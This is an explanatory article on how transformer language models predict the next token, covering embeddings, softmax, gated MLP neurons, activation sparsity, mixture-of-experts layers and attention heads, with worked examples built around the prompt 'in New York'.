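# How transformer layers use attention and MLP neurons to predict the next token

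## What a transformer computes between the prompt and the next token

A transformer is a kind of neural network and the standard design for large language models. Given a stretch of text (the prompt), it assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for", where a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce longer text, such as a chatbot's answer, a program picks one of these, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating these steps to add one piece at a time. If it picked "all", the second run might give "the" a probability of 0.77.

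Everything between the prompt and the probabilities is arithmetic on lists of numbers. One run of it, a forward pass, goes like this:

1. A tokenizer, which is a simple program outside the network, cuts the text into tokens.
2. A lookup table supplies a list of numbers, or vector, for each token.
3. A stack of layers updates the vectors, one layer after another.
4. The last token's vector yields one score for each possible next token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

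### Tokens, vectors and matrices

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are one token each, often including the preceding space, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can handle. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, with an average of 3.94 characters of English per token.

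Each token has an identification number. In Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of the textbook, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. These numbers mean nothing in themselves. They are row numbers in a large table, the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a vector that one can picture as a point (or an arrow from the origin) in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The same token always gets the same row, so "bank" starts out with identical numbers in a text about rivers and a text about money. Making the vector depend on the surrounding text is the work of the layers. (The row carries no word order either. Llama models bring that in during the attention step.)

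Two operations do nearly all of the arithmetic. The first is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$a \cdot b = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_d b_d$$

The dot product of the vector (2, 1) with (3, 0) is 6, with (−1, 2) it is 0, and with (−2, −1) it is −5. The result is positive when two vectors point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions, so it can be used to measure how well they match. The measure is slightly crude, because doubling a vector's length doubles all its dot products without changing its direction.

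The second operation is multiplication by a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each entry of the new vector is the dot product of the old vector with one column of the grid, so multiplying by a matrix performs many match tests at once. A matrix is a linear map, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Two matrices in a row are therefore equivalent to a single matrix, and a deep stack of them would be no more powerful than one. For this reason, a network needs nonlinear steps between its matrices.

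Each layer has an attention step and an MLP step. The attention step copies information from earlier tokens' vectors into later ones. The MLP step passes each token's vector separately through a wide row of neurons, each of which responds when some combination of inputs crosses a soft threshold. Both steps add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Information moves only forward through the text, so the vector at "York" can depend on the "New" before it but not on anything after it.

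### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. A second big matrix, the unembedding, has one column per vocabulary token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* writes the score of a token $w$ as a plain dot product, where $x$ is the final vector and $U_w$ is that token's column:

$$\text{logit}_w = x \cdot U_w$$

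The score is the token's logit. Llama models rescale $x$ before computing it. The network's last step is therefore another match test, repeated for every token in the vocabulary. The better the final vector lines up with the column for "City", the higher the logit of "City".

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. Softmax makes probabilities of them by raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

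$$p_w = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_w}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v}}$$

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* works through this calculation for a four-word vocabulary. The logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.5. Dividing each exponential by 7.5 gives the earlier probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

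The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged, while the difference of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as probable as "the". Researchers studying what part of a model contributes therefore often measure the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens instead of a single logit.

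After the forward pass has produced the logits, the program picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before drawing, it can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens; at 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

### Where the numbers in the matrices come from

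The entries of all these matrices are the model's parameters. No one writes them by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them by next-token prediction. The training program feeds in a passage of real text, and the model produces a probability distribution at every position, not just the last. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

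$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_{\text{next}}$$

With the numbers above, the loss is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Gradient descent calculates which way a small change to each parameter would lower the average loss, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this on the next batch of text. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card reports about 15 trillion tokens of training text. Developers usually then train the model further on instructions and human preferences, which changes the parameters but not the operations in the forward pass.

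The loss has no term for grammar, geography or anything else a person might hope to find inside the model. A model may come to represent such things because they help to predict text, but the training procedure does not label where it represents them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The field of mechanistic interpretability aims to find out what a model has learned by studying its internal computation after training.

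### The size of one model

Llama 3.1 8B is convenient for such work because Meta released its parameters for download in July 2024 and it is fairly small; Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models of 2026 at many trillions of parameters. It has 32 layers, each with 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of 458,752. Each token's vector has 4,096 dimensions. According to a configuration file for a compressed copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the embedding and unembedding are separate matrices. Many other models use one matrix for both.

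From these dimensions one can work out where the parameters are:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 × 32 | 5.64 billion |
| Attention | (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) × 32 | 1.34 billion |
| Embedding and unembedding | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.05 billion |
| Total | | 8.03 billion |

The first row includes a 3 because every neuron in this model has three sets of 4,096 weights, two for reading the token's vector and one for writing the neuron's result back. Two of the four attention matrices in each layer are smaller than the other two because several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) share them.

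The MLPs hold about 70% of the model's parameters, but that share doesn't measure how much they contribute to the prediction. Attention has less than a quarter as many parameters as the MLPs, yet it is the only way one token can affect another token's vector.

### Why "in New York" needs both words

Suppose the prompt is "in New York", with one token for each word. "City" is a likely next token, though a comma or "Times" could also follow. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which started as the embedding of "York".

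*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a zero-layer transformer, in which each token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Since nothing moves information between tokens, the best this model can do is approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token in the training text. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack". The model would also give "City" some probability after "York", since "York" so often comes after "New" in English text. But it would give "City" the same probability after "New York", "the Duke of York" and "the cathedral in York", because in each case it predicts from "York" alone.

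"City" is likely because both the current token is "York" and the token just before it is "New". "New" by itself is a worse predictor because it could lead to "Zealand", "Jersey", "Year", "York" or many other words. Knowing only that "new" occurs somewhere earlier wouldn't help much either, since it also does in "a new book about York".

To get this right, a model has to move information about "New" to the vector at "York", which is a job for attention. It then has to raise the logit of "City" when both words are present, by more than either word alone would justify, and a neuron with a threshold can do that. A real model may well spread this over many heads and neurons, but a reader can compute the small version by hand.

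### Features, ablations and circuits

"The previous token is 'New'" is an example of a feature, a word researchers use loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, to directions in the space of a model's vectors and to the nodes of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces much of the confusion to the word's two senses, which are a thing inside the model and what that thing represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. From here on, "feature" has the second sense and means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". A neuron or a direction may be what carries the feature.

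Neurons and attention heads exist by construction and can be counted, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model". A claim that some neuron carries the feature "this text is French" could therefore turn out to be false.

One way to test such claims is ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and running the model again to see how its predictions change. If an attention head moves information about "New" to the position of "York", then ablating it should lower the logit of "City" relative to other candidate tokens. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use averages for their main tests. They note that using zero is simpler but may put the model in a state that ordinary text does not produce, which makes the effect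 hard to interpret. Both kinds of ablation measure how much a component matters for certain inputs, but they don't by themselves establish which feature the component carries.

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. "Accounts for" needs a test too, and Arora and colleagues use two. Let $m$ be some measure of the behaviour, for instance the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". Ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, and compare the result with the whole model $M$ and with a model in which everything is ablated, $\varnothing$:

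$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the logit gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 3.6 for the circuit alone, then faithfulness is 0.9. The second test, completeness, applies the same formula to the rest of the model with the circuit ablated. A score near 0 is good because it means little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. It also has to be small, because the whole model trivially gets both scores.

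Two questions remain: how heads and neurons that all add to the same vectors together arrive at "City" and not "Minster", and whether neurons, heads and layers are the right parts to study. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into these units, partly because single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study "learned features" instead, which are units that a second network extracts from the first. Arora and colleagues dispute that learned features are necessary, at least for tracing circuits. In their tests, circuits made of plain MLP neurons were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of learned features.

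## From the threshold neuron to the gated neuron, 1943 to today

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers go back to a simplified model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Each input to their unit is 0 or 1, and the unit "fires", or outputs 1, if enough inputs are 1. Networks of these units can carry out logical operations like "and" and "or", but someone has to choose the connections by hand. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning with his perceptron, which has an adjustable weight for each input. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adds each input to its weight or subtracts it.

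With weights $w$, input $x$ and a number $b$ called the bias, a perceptron fires if

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

The bias sets how well the input has to match the weights. If $b$ is −1.5, the unit fires when the dot product is above 1.5.

### What one threshold can't do

The inputs for which $w \cdot x + b$ is zero form a boundary. It is a straight line if the input has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions if it has 4,096. The unit fires for every input on one side and none on the other. Changing the weights turns the boundary, and changing the bias shifts it.

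A single flat cut is not always enough. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit has to stay off for (0, 0), so $b \le 0$. It has to fire for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Since $b \le 0$, $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is also positive, so the unit fires for (1, 1), where it should be off.

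A network with two layers can solve the problem. One unit fires if at least one input is on (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5), and a second fires if both are on (weights 1 and 1, bias −1.5). A third unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, with a bias of −0.5, and fires only when exactly one input is on. This network is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP).

A threshold neuron is hard to train with gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights. These changes usually have no effect because the neuron's output is flat everywhere except at the jump. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) recount in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* that researchers first replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sigmoid worked less well as networks got deeper, and a simpler function, ReLU, replaced it.

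Some nonlinear function has to be there, since two matrices in a row are equivalent to one. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ hold the input weights of all the neurons, $W_{\text{out}}$ their output weights, and $f$ be the activation function:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(xW_{\text{in}} + b)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Without the activation function $f$, the MLP would compute $x(W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}})$ plus a constant. In a model with Llama 3.1 8B's dimensions, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a constant vector could then replace a layer's 14,336 neurons. Such an MLP could not respond specifically to the combination "New York". A preceding "New" would add the same amount to the logit of "City" whether the current token was "York", "Jersey" or "Zealand".

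### The "in New York" neuron

Let $x_1$ be 1 if the current token is "York", and $x_2$ be 1 if the previous token is "New" (which an attention head has to copy over first). A neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1.5 computes

$$z = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$$

and passes $z$ through its activation function. In a real model $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be directions in the token's vector instead of separate entries. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a neuron whose input weights are their sum gives the same $z$.

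| Inputs on | $z$ | Hard threshold | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| One | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Neither | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.27 |

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is $\max(0, z)$. Its output is still exactly zero below the threshold, but above it the output grows with the input, so it also indicates how far the input is past the threshold. The slope there is always 1, which makes training easier. The first transformers used ReLU.

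GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) came out of an analogy with dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel let the chance of survival depend on the input. A neuron keeps $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and otherwise outputs zero. The average outcome is the activation function:

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

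For $z = 0.5$, the output is 0.5 × 0.69, or 0.35. For $z = -0.5$, it is −0.5 × 0.31, or −0.15, so the neuron has a small negative output even when only one word is present. "Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" suggests that the curve's bends make complicated functions easier to approximate. GELU beat ReLU in the paper's tests, but not by much. On one image benchmark, the error rate was 20.74% with GELU and 21.77% with ReLU.

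SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) has the same form with a sigmoid in place of $\Phi$:

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed the sigmoid-weighted linear unit in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, for programs that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. The function's lowest value is about −0.28, at $z \approx -1.28$. They call this dip a "soft floor" and argue that it discourages very large weights. Other researchers call the function Swish.

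In the "in New York" neuron, SiLU's activation with neither word present (−0.27) is nearly as large in magnitude as with both (0.31), mostly because the weights and bias are small. If we multiply them by 10, $z$ becomes 5 with both words, −5 with one and −15 with neither, and SiLU gives 4.97, −0.03 and practically 0. Training can make a soft threshold about as sharp as it needs to be by using larger weights.

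### Multiplying two readings of the input

Most current models have moved on to neurons that take two dot products with the token's vector instead of one. In such a gated neuron, the first reading goes through the activation function and the second multiplies the result:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\text{gate} \cdot x) \times (\text{up} \cdot x)$$

"Gate" and "up" are the neuron's two sets of input weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, named this version SwiGLU, from Swish and "gated linear unit". To see whether it helped, Shazeer trained eight models that differed only in their MLPs. A gated neuron has three sets of weights instead of two, so the gated models got 2,048 neurons per layer and the others 3,072, which kept the total size equal. The last column is the average loss per token on held-out text, where lower is better:

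| MLP | Activation of one neuron ($g$ = gate reading, $u$ = up reading) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 1.677 |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | 1.679 |
| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | 1.683 |
| GLU | $\sigma(g)\,u$ | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | $g\,u$ | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | $\max(0, g)\,u$ | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | $g\,\sigma(g)\,u$ | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | $g\,\Phi(g)\,u$ | 1.633 |

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function didn't help here, but multiplying two readings together helped a lot. The bilinear MLP, which uses this product with no activation function, gets about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) repeated the comparison with models of 223 million parameters and found the same pattern, with a final loss of 1.865 for the standard transformer, 1.863 with GELU and 1.806 with SwiGLU.

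Nobody has a good account of why this works. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. The advantage may not be universal. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) tested squared ReLU, which has no gate and outputs $\max(0, z)^2$. At equal size, it did better than SwiGLU in models of 75 and 152 million parameters, and a mixture of the two kinds of neuron did slightly better still. These were small models trained on about a billion tokens each, so the results are weak evidence about what would be best at the scale of Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU.

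A few numbers show how a gated neuron behaves:

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −6 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −6 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 6 |

When the gate reading is well above zero, the activation is close to the product of the two readings, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on the up reading. When the gate reading is well below zero, the neuron is nearly off. The neuron still has a soft threshold, but it now applies only to the gate reading.

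This makes "York and New" easy to detect. Suppose the gate reading is 3 if the current token is "York" and otherwise 0, and the up reading is 2 if the previous token is "New" and otherwise 0. The activation is 5.7 with both words and exactly 0 with only one, because one factor is then zero. The neuron needs no bias, and the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B have none. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives their full equation, in which the only parameters are the three matrices. An ungated neuron in the same model would have to get its bias of −1.5 from a part of the token's vector that is about the same in every text.

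A single gated neuron can even compute XOR. If each input is +1 or −1, and one input is the gate reading and the other is the up reading, the neuron's activation is negative exactly when the inputs differ.

### Two directions per neuron

A neuron with one set of input weights responds to one direction in the space of token vectors. A gated neuron has two sets, which define a gate direction and an up direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that when a gated neuron is strongly active, the directions that matter are the sum and the difference of these two, rather than the gate and up directions themselves.

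Their derivation starts from the case where the gate reading $g$ is large. SiLU($g$) is then close to $g$, so the activation is close to $g \times u$. The direction in which a small change to $x$ raises this product fastest is its gradient:

$$\nabla a \approx u \cdot \text{gate} + g \cdot \text{up}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equally large and both positive, this points along up + gate. If $u$ is negative instead, it points along up − gate. The same result follows from rewriting the product as a difference of two squares:

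$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

The first square is large when $x$ lies along up + gate, in either direction, and it makes the activation positive. The second is large when $x$ lies along up − gate, in either direction, and it makes the activation negative. The gate is nearly shut when $g$ is negative, which rules out one direction for each square, so a strongly negative activation means that $x$ points toward gate − up. With readings of 3 and 2, the squares are 25 and 1, and a quarter of the difference is 6.

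This relies on the two readings being similar in size. If one were ten times the other, the gradient would lie almost entirely along a single set of weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore checked 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common, and nearly all had a positive gate reading. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and attribute this to gate and up being perpendicular. However, it instead requires gate and up to be about equally long, since the dot product of their sum and their difference is $|\text{up}|^2 - |\text{gate}|^2$.

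The positive and negative sides of a gated neuron respond to different inputs and push the output in opposite directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one per sign. This gives Llama 3.1 8B 917,504 units instead of 458,752. Averaging a neuron's activations over many texts can be misleading because the two sides partly cancel.

### How many neurons are active at once

In a ReLU model this is easy to measure, because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the nonzero activations in T5-Base, a Google language model with 3,072 neurons per layer. Before training, about half were nonzero, as expected with random weights. After training, only 3.0% were, or about 90 neurons per layer for a given token. The active neurons varied by token. In the first layer, 93.5% of neurons were active on less than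 a tenth of the tokens, yet none was permanently off. Wider models had more active neurons but a smaller percentage of them.

The training objective does not require this sparsity. It does not seem to depend on meaningful data either. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on completely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. They suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they show for a simplified model that the first gradient steps push activations down.

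Their measure doesn't work for gated neurons. In the largest mixed model that Ge trained, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, but almost none of the SwiGLU activations were. The SwiGLU activations still cluster around zero, so one can instead measure how many of them a model can do without.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, answered this by setting the smallest activations in every layer to zero and running the model on a range of standard tests. The table gives the largest share they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy, for models before and after training on instructions:

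| Model | Neurons per layer | Removable, before | Removable, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 84% |

Larger models again tolerate more zeroing. A low gate value alone is a poor sign that a neuron doesn't matter, because the product of the two readings has to be small. When Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed only the smallest gate values in the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, they could remove just 28%.

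In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the average loss and so is more sensitive to small changes than test accuracy. Keeping only the largest 30% of activations raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

These figures are much less extreme than T5's 3%, though the two measures are not really comparable. T5's figure is based on exact zeros, which contribute nothing, while the new tests remove activations that contribute something the model can do without. The tests also differ in how strict they are, and a better choice of cut-off for each layer might allow more activations to be removed.

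### Is there still a threshold?

A gated neuron's activations approach zero gradually from both sides, so no particular value separates "on" from "off". Researchers who want a short list of active neurons keep the $k$ largest activations in a layer, positive or negative, and treat the rest as off. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a $k$ of around 50 or 60 per token. They prefer ranking to a fixed cut-off because typical activations get larger from layer to layer. In the Qwen 3 models, the smallest activation kept is about ten times as large in late layers as in early ones.

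Whether a neuron is "on" now depends on the other neurons' activations, so an activation of 2 could make the list for one token and miss it for another. Keeping 64 of Gemma 3 4B's 10,240 neurons also means discarding over 99% of them, far more than in the cuts that models tolerate well. Without further adjustment, Shabalin and Piotrowski's MLP outputs matched the originals less closely than a constant average would have. They think this is largely because Gemma 3 rescales the output afterwards. Training one correcting matrix per layer brought the model's predictions much closer to the original's, but the output vectors still differed considerably.

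The objection is right about the individual neuron, whose only threshold is a soft one in its gate. "A few neurons are on" is more accurate as a description of a whole layer, because the largest activations carry much of what matters for the prediction, though the many small ones carry some of the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect, from informal checks, that low activations can be just as interpretable as high ones.

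### Mixture-of-experts: switching neurons by the group

Most of the largest open models again use a hard on/off switch, but for groups of neurons instead of single ones. Such a model splits each MLP into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model doesn't compute the others, so it can have far more parameters than it uses for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Kimi (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts per layer, with 16 active per token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active parameters at 104 billion.

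*GC-MoE K3* (2026) sets out the MLP step of a K3 layer in detail:

1. The router takes the dot product of the token's vector, which has 7,168 dimensions, with a learned vector for each of the 896 experts. A sigmoid turns each result into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a correction to each expert's score and picks the 16 highest. (Corrections like this usually serve to spread the tokens more evenly over the experts.)
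3. A matrix compresses the token's vector to 3,584 dimensions, and each chosen expert, an MLP with 3,072 gated neurons, processes the compressed vector.
4. The layer adds up the 16 results, weighted by their uncorrected scores, and expands the sum back to full size.
5. Two further experts, also with 3,072 neurons each, process the full vector of every token, whatever the router picks. The layer adds their output too.

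The compression in step 3 is fairly new and saves computation. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* traces the design to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot released a successor to K3, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, and the main change Raschka lists is to its attention.

The widths allow a count of how many neurons a layer has and how many it computes for one token. Those for the two middle models come from Shabalin and Piotrowski:

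| Model | Neurons in one layer | Computed per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (no experts) | 14,336 | 14,336 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 92,224 | 7,744 | 8.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 131,584 | 4,608 | 3.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,758,656 | 55,296 | 2.0% |

The router applies a row of match tests and ranks the results, much like the top-$k$ cut that researchers apply to neurons. But the model was trained with the router's cut in place, so nothing is lost by it, and neurons in the experts that were not selected have no activation at all. The selected experts still show the softer kind of sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts of a Qwen 3 model, which uses 8 out of 128 per token, could do without at least as large a share of their activations as ordinary MLPs could.

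The "in New York" neuron can therefore respond at "York" only if the router selects the expert that contains it. The router normally bases its choice on the token's current vector, which by then can include information about "New". DeepSeek-V4's first few layers, however, assign experts by a fixed rule based on the token's ID number, so "York" gets the same experts after "New" as after "the Duke of".

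K3 also changes the neuron itself. Its activation function, SiTU (sigmoid tanh unit), puts a ceiling on both readings:

$$a = \left[4\tanh(g/4)\,\sigma(g)\right] \times \left[25\tanh(u/25)\right]$$

The function tanh is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones, so the new function is nearly the same as SwiGLU when the readings are small. But the gate factor can't exceed 4 and the up factor can't exceed 25, so no activation can be larger than 100. Kimi says the new function controls activations better, which helps keep training stable at this size. The limit on the gate factor also affects the argument about two directions, which assumes that the gate factor keeps growing with the gate reading. Once a K3 neuron's gate reading is well above 4, increasing it changes almost nothing, and the neuron responds only to its up direction.

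## How attention relates tokens, 2014 to today

Attention began as a way to improve machine translation. The neural translators of 2014 were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector after each word. One network compressed the English sentence into a fixed-length vector, and a second wrote the French sentence from that vector. This worked worst on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives the example of a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients. Near the end, the translator translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that means "based on his state of health".

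Their solution was to keep a vector $h_j$ for every source word, and to compute a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

A small neural network scored how relevant each source word was to the next word of the translation, and softmax turned the scores into the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The word "the" in "the man" could be "le", "la", "les" or "l'" in French, and the model could draw on "man" as well as "the" to translate it. Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75, and the model no longer got worse on long sentences.

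This model still relied on recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed them and called the result the transformer. A recurrent network can't process word 50 before it has finished word 49, so training is hard to spread over parallel hardware, and information from an early word has to survive every step in between. In a transformer, any token can draw on any other in a single step, but the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. The new model beat the best earlier English–German systems by more than 2 BLEU points after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs. It had one half for reading and one for writing, whereas most of today's language models have only the writing half.

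### One attention head, step by step

A head starts by multiplying each token's current vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q \qquad k_i = x_i W_K \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query $q_i$ and the keys $k_j$ determine which tokens position $i$ takes information from, and the values $v_j$ are the information it takes. All three are much shorter than $x_i$. They have 64 dimensions in the 2017 model, where $x_i$ has 512, and 128 in Llama 3.1 8B, where $x_i$ has 4,096. The head then does the following:

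1. It scores each pair of tokens with a scaled dot product, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys.
2. A mask replaces the score of every later token with $-\infty$.
3. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. The head adds up the values, multiplied by their weights.
5. An output matrix $W_O$ expands the sum to full length, and the model adds the result to the token's vector.

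The scaling in step 1 is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then the dot product of 64 entries has a standard deviation of 8. A difference of 8 between two scores would give one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Softmax is nearly flat in that range, so the gradients would be small. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ reduces the standard deviation to 1.

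The mask is necessary because training tests the prediction at every position at once. At "New", the token to predict is "York", and without the mask a head could copy it from the next position.

For the prompt "in New York", suppose the scores at "York" are 0, 4 and 1:

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | "New" feature in its value | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
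| New | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |
| York | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The head copies about 0.94 of the "New" feature to York's position. The output matrix has to write this copy in a different direction from the one that means "the current token is 'New'", or later layers could not distinguish the two. The "in New York" neuron then receives 0.94 instead of 1 as its second input. This lowers $z$ from 0.5 to 0.44 in the ungated version and the activation from 5.7 to about 5.4 in the gated version, and neither change matters much.

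A head produces only one weighted average per position, so if it gives 0.94 of its weight to "New", only 0.06 is left for all other tokens. Transformers therefore run several heads in parallel. The 2017 model has 8 per layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, with each group of four sharing its key and value matrices. Vaswani and colleagues describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently, though heads in later layers can use the output of earlier ones.

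### How position enters

In these steps, only the mask depends on word order. The attention score from "York" to "New" would be the same in "New York" as in "New rules for York".

Vaswani and colleagues encoded token order by adding a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each embedding, with a different pattern for each position. Shifting the pattern by a fixed number of tokens is a linear operation, so an attention head's matrices can learn to pick out the previous token. GPT-2 instead learns a vector for each position.

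Llama models use rotary position embedding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between them. Suppose one pair rotates by 1 radian per token, and the head's matrices offset its query from its key by 1 radian. At a distance of $d$ tokens, this pair contributes an amount proportional to $\cos(d - 1)$. The cosine is 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the previous one and 0.54 for the one before that. But it is 0.96 for the token seven places back, so the head needs other pairs, which rotate at different speeds, to distinguish that token from the previous one.

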